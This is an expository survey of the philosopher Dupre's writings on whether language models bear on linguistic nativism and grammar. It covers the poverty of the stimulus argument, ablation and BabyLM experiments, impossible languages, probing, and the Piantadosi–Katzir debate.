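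They do not discuss Dupre by name, but in a note they answer the related objection that people have an underlying competence and networks have only performance. They reply that researchers can draw the distinction inside a network too, by separating the information it stores from the process that extracts it. They add that linguists know human competence only by inferring it from performance, and may infer a network's competence in the same way.

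Neither reply fully answers Dupre's argument. He agrees that linguists infer competence from behaviour, but a network could have a competence that differs from a speaker's. The convergence argument is a better answer, though it works only if people and networks are solving the same problem. Dupre thinks they are not, because a human grammar also has to be one that could evolve and that a child could acquire.

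Futrell and Mahowald also describe an idealised version of the proposal that Dupre rejects. In this version, researchers find a single unit in a network that is active exactly when one word "c-commands" another, a relation between positions in a sentence's tree that many generative theories rely on. They conclude that the relation is useful for processing English and that a system can learn it with little built-in knowledge of language. They can then use the same method to compare rival theories of sentence structure. Futrell and Mahowald stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result.

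### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries in 2026. Several of the first fourteen commentaries are relevant to Dupre's argument, though he wrote none of them.

The most relevant one concerns whether constructions that look different share an underlying operation, which is almost the same kind of question as the sentences about Mikhail raise. English speakers reject "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" because "what" cannot move out of a phrase like "the claim that humans need". They also reject "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need" and "Syntax is easy for the engineers to ignore the claim that humans need". Lidz and Howitt point out that related restrictions appear in many constructions and in unrelated languages. Generative linguists explain this by giving the constructions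 a common structure.

Language models do not clearly treat these constructions as one. In a 2024 study, Howitt and colleagues gave a model extra training on acceptable sentences of the type "It was syntax that the humans needed". The model then correctly applied the restriction to that type, but stopped applying it to the type with "easy". However, Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald reported in 2025 that intervening on a model's internal states revealed structure shared across several of these constructions. Lidz and Howitt reply that this result depends on how similar the chosen constructions look on the surface.

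This exchange suggests that it would be hard to use a network to judge linguistic analyses. Lidz and Howitt take the 2024 result as a failure of the model, with good reason, given the evidence from other languages. But a linguist who discounts a network when it disagrees with a well-supported analysis can't give it much weight when the analysis is in doubt. Researchers would first have to show that networks usually get the settled cases right. Kallini and Potts propose something like this for possible and impossible languages, repeatedly changing the models until they separate the two more reliably.

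Other evidence goes against a strong reading of Dupre's claim that text hides structure. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on English-like text in which every verb was right next to its subject, then tested them on sentences such as "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The networks preferred "is", as people do, even though the training text was equally consistent with making the verb agree with the nearest noun, which would give "are". Like Manning's result, this shows that networks can find hierarchical structure, but not that they represent anything like a silent copy.

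Researchers with no attachment to generative grammar also disagree about whether people and networks face the same problem. Culbertson, Kirby and Smith study how languages evolve by having people learn a miniature language and pass it on to others. The language becomes simple and useless for communication when participants only have to learn and reproduce it, but develops structure more like that of real languages when they also have to communicate with it. The three conclude that predicting the next word is only one narrow part of what shapes human language. Bunzeck and colleagues, who favour usage-based linguistics, similarly object that language models lack social interaction. These critics reach a conclusion close to Dupre's without relying on innate grammar or hidden movement, which makes it harder to dismiss as a product of generative theory.

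By contrast, Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, regards language models as proof that a system can acquire a productive grammar without starting from abstract rules and categories, even though they need implausibly large amounts of text. This doesn't contradict Dupre's claim about *fPerf* and *fComp*, but it weakens one reason for thinking that children must begin with a grammar, an assumption his argument needs. Lampinen, of Google DeepMind, suggests that differences in variety may explain some of the gap between how much data models and children need. One standard training collection repeated a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times, which added millions of words with almost nothing new to learn from them.

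Dupre assumed that a model could master acceptable English, but the same assumption may have been too generous for other languages, at least until recently. Ármannsson and colleagues tested 2024 models on a common pattern of gender agreement in Icelandic. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Newer models may well do better, but the result is still a reason not to draw conclusions about language in general from success in English.

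In practice, a network's owner may also prevent linguists from examining its internal workings. Dingemanse and Cuskley note that thousands of papers from 2021 to 2023 relied on one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which the company withdrew in late 2023, so nobody could repeat the work. Linguists can examine models with public weights instead, but developers often release these without the training data, which makes it hard to tell what a model generalised and what it had already seen.

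Heinz and Rawski complain that language models have revealed almost no new linguistic phenomena. Futrell and Mahowald offer one candidate. Networks of the kind behind current language models have trouble learning rules whose result flips whenever a single element changes, such as a rule that a word is well formed only if it contains an odd number of some sound. Human languages also seem to avoid such rules, and researchers came to see this as a general property of language partly by studying which rules networks have trouble learning. If that holds up, it is a contribution to linguistics. But it concerns which languages are easy to learn, where Dupre already expected networks to be useful, and it does not help determine the structure of "Mikhail seems to read".

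## Writings on language models from 2022 to 2026

### From grammar to meaning

In June 2022, Dupre and the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gave a talk in Oslo, "Uncanny Performance, Divergent Competence", which raised doubts about meaning similar to those his 2021 paper had raised about grammar. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, they argue that mainstream assumptions about how to build and use language models undermine the idea that the models, having acquired their words from people, interpret those words as people do. Engineers train a model to make better predictions, whereas several case studies from cognitive science suggest that children's minds develop in a radically different way.

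An argument from child development need not rely on the silent copies and hidden movement of the 2021 paper. In his encyclopedia entry, Dupre describes the kind of finding that could support one. Speakers of Kannada, a language of southwestern India, can use a particle to show that one participant causes a change in another. Whenever the particle appears, the sentence has this causal meaning. The number of participants is a less reliable cue, since "Dorothy melted Elphaba" and "Dorothy saw Elphaba" both have two, but only the first describes Dorothy causing a change. Jeffrey Lidz, Henry Gleitman and Lila Gleitman asked three-year-olds to act out Kannada sentences with toys. The children relied on the number of participants and apparently ignored the particle, although a learner aiming only to predict well should have used the particle.

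But children who start out ignoring the particle still grow up to be ordinary speakers of Kannada. Two learners can develop differently and arrive at the same interpretation, so the argument also needs a reason to think that models and people end up with different interpretations.

The chapter version of the talk is in *Communicating with AI* (2026), an open-access collection edited by Herman Cappelen and Rachel Sterken for Oxford University Press. A bookseller listed its publication date as about 29 September 2026.

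### Compact descriptions

Dupre returned to grammar in "Acquiring a Language vs. Inducing a Grammar", published in *Cognition* in 2024. He summarises the case from this paper and the 2021 one in "Innateness and (Large) Language Models", a 2026 supplement to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. There he describes machine learning as finding patterns in data and capturing them compactly. He argues that the most compact description of a body of text, even one that extends well to new text, is unlikely to be the best description of speakers' grammatical rules.

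Text mixes grammar with the other influences on performance, and it also combines the effects of several linguistic systems. The "-s" in "she walks" depends on a rule of syntax, which makes the verb agree with its subject, and a rule of morphology, which determines the form of that agreement. A system that only has to predict the "-s" does not need to distinguish the two rules.

Some theorists think children also look for compact descriptions. On Bayesian accounts, which treat learning as weighing hypotheses by their probability, a child looks for the simplest grammar that fits what people say. If so, children and machines may be doing much the same thing. Dupre can reply that children consider a narrower range of grammars, but then he has to show that something innate narrows it.

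### The poverty of the stimulus

*Innateness and Language* replaced Fiona Cowie's entry of the same title, which the encyclopedia first published in 2008. Dupre builds his version around the poverty of the stimulus argument. A nativist who uses this argument has to specify something adults know about their language, the speech children hear, and the general learning methods available to children.

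In Chomsky's example about English questions, a child who has heard only pairs such as "The man is tall" and "Is the man tall?" could adopt any of the rules below, because the rules give different results only for sentences with more than one auxiliary verb.

| Rule | Question formed from "The man who is tall is in the room" |
|---|---|
| Move the main auxiliary to the front | "Is the man who is tall in the room?" |
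| Move the first auxiliary to the front | "Is the man who tall is in the room?" |
| Move any auxiliary to the front | Either of these |

Adults always move the main auxiliary. They could not find it by counting words, because a subject can be any length and contain auxiliaries of its own.

Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz looked for evidence that children could use to learn this. In recordings of adults talking to a child, they found "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" The speaker has moved the main "is" and left "was" in place, which rules out moving the first auxiliary. Julie Anne Legate and Charles Yang replied that such sentences made up only about 0.05 per cent of the recordings, so some children might never hear one. They added that a child who learned from such rare examples would also learn from other people's slips of the tongue.

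The percentage may make the evidence sound scarcer than it is. If a child hears 2 million words a year in utterances of about five words, 0.05 per cent of those utterances is 200 useful sentences. Legate and Yang's point about slips is harder to answer, since they could easily be more common than the useful sentences.

Howard Lasnik and Lidz raised a different problem, which is that the sentence about the dolly is still compatible with moving any auxiliary. A Bayesian learner might rule this out because nobody says "Is the man who tall is in the room?". Andrew Perfors and colleagues have shown that a model can use this kind of absence to learn that English speakers say "Manish donated the money to the museum" but not "Manish donated the museum the money". This helps the empiricist, but Dupre points out that anyone who rejects nativism has to answer every example of the argument, not just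 the famous ones.

Some of the other examples come from children's mistakes. For English speakers, "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" means that he ordered neither. For Mandarin speakers, the equivalent sentence means that he ordered at most one of them. Yet young children learning Mandarin start with the English interpretation, which they can't have copied from adults. Nativists explain this as a way of avoiding errors that nobody would correct. A child learning Mandarin who thinks the sentence means "neither" will discover the mistake on hearing it when Ted ordered only pasta. A child learning English who started with the looser meaning would never hear a use that revealed the mistake, because the looser meaning is also true whenever Ted ordered neither.

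The evidence is mixed, since children learning Korean seem to choose between interpretations at random in a related case. Still, it suggests that researchers should compare models with children partway through learning, as well as finished models with adults.

Innate abilities that guide language learning can also be unspecific to language. Infants a few months old hear a sharp boundary between "b" and "p", although the sounds differ only by degrees in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate. This helps them learn to talk, but chinchillas hear a similar boundary between "d" and "t", so the ability is unlikely to be specific to language.

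In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suggestive, But Inconclusive, Lines of Research into Nativism*, Dupre argues that other evidence for nativism is weaker than the poverty of the stimulus argument. Nativists often mention how quickly children learn to speak, but nobody knows how long a child without innate help would take. Others have pointed to a British family in which severe language difficulties ran through several generations. In 2001 researchers traced these to a defect in the gene FoxP2, which became known as the "language gene". But the gene also affects the heart, lungs and digestive system. The affected relatives also had difficulty moving their faces and mouths, and their average IQ was lower than that of the other relatives. By contrast, opponents of the poverty of the stimulus argument know what they would have to show.

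### What a language model would have to show

A fluent language model seems to be what those opponents need, because engineers have not written grammatical rules into it. Dupre draws on Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman for the conditions that such a model must meet. In 2022 they recommended "ablation" experiments, in which researchers remove from the training text the sentences that a child supposedly needs to learn a construction, then test whether the model still masters it.

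In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained language models on text without phrases such as "a beautiful five days". The models still gave these phrases a higher probability than versions with the words in the wrong order, probably because they had generalised from more common phrases such as "a few days". This shows that a learner can learn the pattern without seeing examples of it. The result supports a conclusion about children only if the models have no advantage that children lack.

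Language models' most obvious advantage over children is the amount of text they receive. Dupre cites an estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million in ten years. Developers train recent large models on tens of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion is more than 140,000 times the upper estimate for a ten-year-old. Tokens are often only parts of words, but adjusting for this barely narrows the gap.

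Researchers who enter the BabyLM challenge train models on just 10 or 100 million tokens. They have tried different learning methods, kinds of input and training schedules, and have shown that models can acquire some linguistic abilities without enormous amounts of text. Dupre calls the results preliminary and thinks both sides can take encouragement from them. The smaller limit is the fairer test, because at the rates Dupre uses, a child hears 10 million words in one and a half to five years but would need at least 14 years to hear 100 million.

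Children can also see what people are talking about, and most language models cannot. This seems to strengthen the case against nativism, since a model trained only on text learns without help that children have. Dupre warns that extra information helps only a learner who can use it. More information also means more hypotheses to consider, and children seem to ignore much of what is in front of them.

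Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested what a system could learn from one child's surroundings. Over about a year and a half, the child wore a camera that recorded what was in view and what people said. The researchers trained one network on the images and another on the words, and adjusted them so that a word and the scene it came with had similar internal representations. They then gave the system a word and had it choose the matching picture from a small set. It did about as well as CLIP, an image classifier trained on far more data, though it did poorly with objects such as toys that vary a lot in appearance. Dupre accepts that children's experience may contain more usable information than some nativists have claimed. But the test was about naming visible things, so it provides little evidence about how children learn to form questions.

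Even a model with only a child's experience might have an advantage built into its design. Engineers designed the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, to process language. Its "attention" mechanism can connect words that are far apart, such as "keys" and "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Dupre cites a 2020 study in which several kinds of network showed no bias towards hierarchical structure. In another study from that year, however, Eugene Kharitonov and Rahma Chaabouni trained networks on a few examples that fitted a hierarchical rule and a linear rule equally well. The transformers seemed to learn the hierarchical rule, while some networks without attention learned the linear one.

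*No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) suggests how a model could have a bias towards hierarchy without anyone intending it. Researchers keep the network designs that work and abandon the others, in a process similar to natural selection. A model's abilities therefore reflect this history of selection as well as its training, and only the training resembles a child's learning. Such a bias would not show that nativists are right, however. If it also helped networks learn things unrelated to language, empiricists could attribute the same bias to children without giving up their view.

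Research on "impossible languages", which could serve for communication but which children would not naturally learn, complicates the question of bias. Andrea Moro, Matteo Greco and Stefano Cappa argued in 2023 that language models can learn these languages as well as human ones, and so are of little use for understanding what makes human languages special. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the first claim in 2024 by training models on altered versions of English. The models learned rules like those of human languages more easily than rules found in no known language, such as reversing the words or moving every even-numbered word to the front.

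Dupre sees a tension between using language models to study human language and using them to argue against nativism. Researchers studying human language welcome a bias toward human-like languages, but a model with that bias built in is poor evidence against nativism. To use models for both purposes, they must show that the bias comes from general limits on recognising patterns or compressing information. One promising example is the trouble networks have with rules whose result flips whenever one element changes, because such rules are not peculiar to language.

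### Knowing the same language

Suppose a model had a child's experience, had no bias specific to language, and wrote perfect English. Dupre would still ask whether it knew the same rules as English speakers, because the poverty of the stimulus argument is about what people know, not what they say.

The simplest experiments look at a model's output. In 2019 Yoav Goldberg found that BERT, an early transformer, almost always preferred the correct singular or plural verb, even when other nouns came between the verb and its subject. To find out how a model does this, researchers can train a second system, called a probe, to detect a grammatical property in the model's internal activity. They can then alter the activity the probe identified. If altering what looks like the representation of a plural subject makes the model prefer singular verbs, that activity was helping to produce the choice.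 Dupre thinks methods of this kind offer the best hope of discovering a model's competence.

This requirement can seem unfair to empiricists. If a model counts against nativism only when its rules match those of a generative grammar, nativists set the standard for testing their own theory. Millière points out that generative linguists justify their sharp distinction between competence and performance partly by claiming that children could not learn a language from exposure alone. If models weaken that claim, they also weaken one reason for separating competence so sharply from what people say.

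Dupre's argument is stronger where the evidence for hidden structure comes from speakers' judgements. English speakers accept "Selim will sell his car and his bike" but reject "What will Selim sell and his bike?", however they learned to do so. Linguists call phrases that block questions in this way "islands".

### Models as theories of language

Steven Piantadosi draws the opposite conclusion from the success of language models. His "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language" (circulated in 2023, published in 2024) begins by observing that large models rarely make grammatical mistakes. He argues that if linguists judge theories by how well they predict, these models are the best theory of language anyone has. Since the models don't sharply separate syntax from semantics or begin with innate grammatical knowledge, he thinks linguists should abandon both ideas.

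Katzir (2023) replied soon afterwards in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition*. He rejected the claim that language models are theories of human linguistic cognition, and better ones than generative linguists have produced. He did not object to examining the models with the tools of cognitive science, which others had already done fruitfully.

Dupre says an encyclopedia entry is not the place to evaluate Piantadosi's claims, but he explains how they bear on the poverty of the stimulus argument. Piantadosi denies its first step, that children acquire the rules generative linguists describe. He thinks they acquire something that is more a matter of degree, in which syntax and meaning are intertwined, and which a child could more plausibly learn from experience. Dupre answers that Piantadosi still has to explain the evidence that led linguists to posit such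 rules, including islands. If a model gives "What will Selim sell and his bike?" a low probability, that predicts that speakers will reject the sentence but doesn't explain why.

This is another form of the explanatory debt in Dupre's 2019 paper. He suggests that Piantadosi's supporters might begin to address it through research on impossible languages, which could show why networks find some patterns harder than others. In his 2022 paper, which is also relevant to the dispute, he argues that linguists often give up easy gains in prediction for the sake of a grammar that a child could acquire. Piantadosi could reply that they were wrong to do so. A model that made fewer mistakes would not settle the two men's disagreement about what a theory of language is for.

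### The Oxford Handbook

Dupre edited the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Linguistics* with Kate Hazel Stanton and Ryan Nefdt. He reviewed Nefdt's book *Language, Science, and Structure* in 2024. His encyclopedia entry dates the handbook to 2026, although PhilPeople still listed it as forthcoming in June of that year. Dupre recommends Chapter 25, by Millière, as a thorough overview of how researchers test language models' knowledge.
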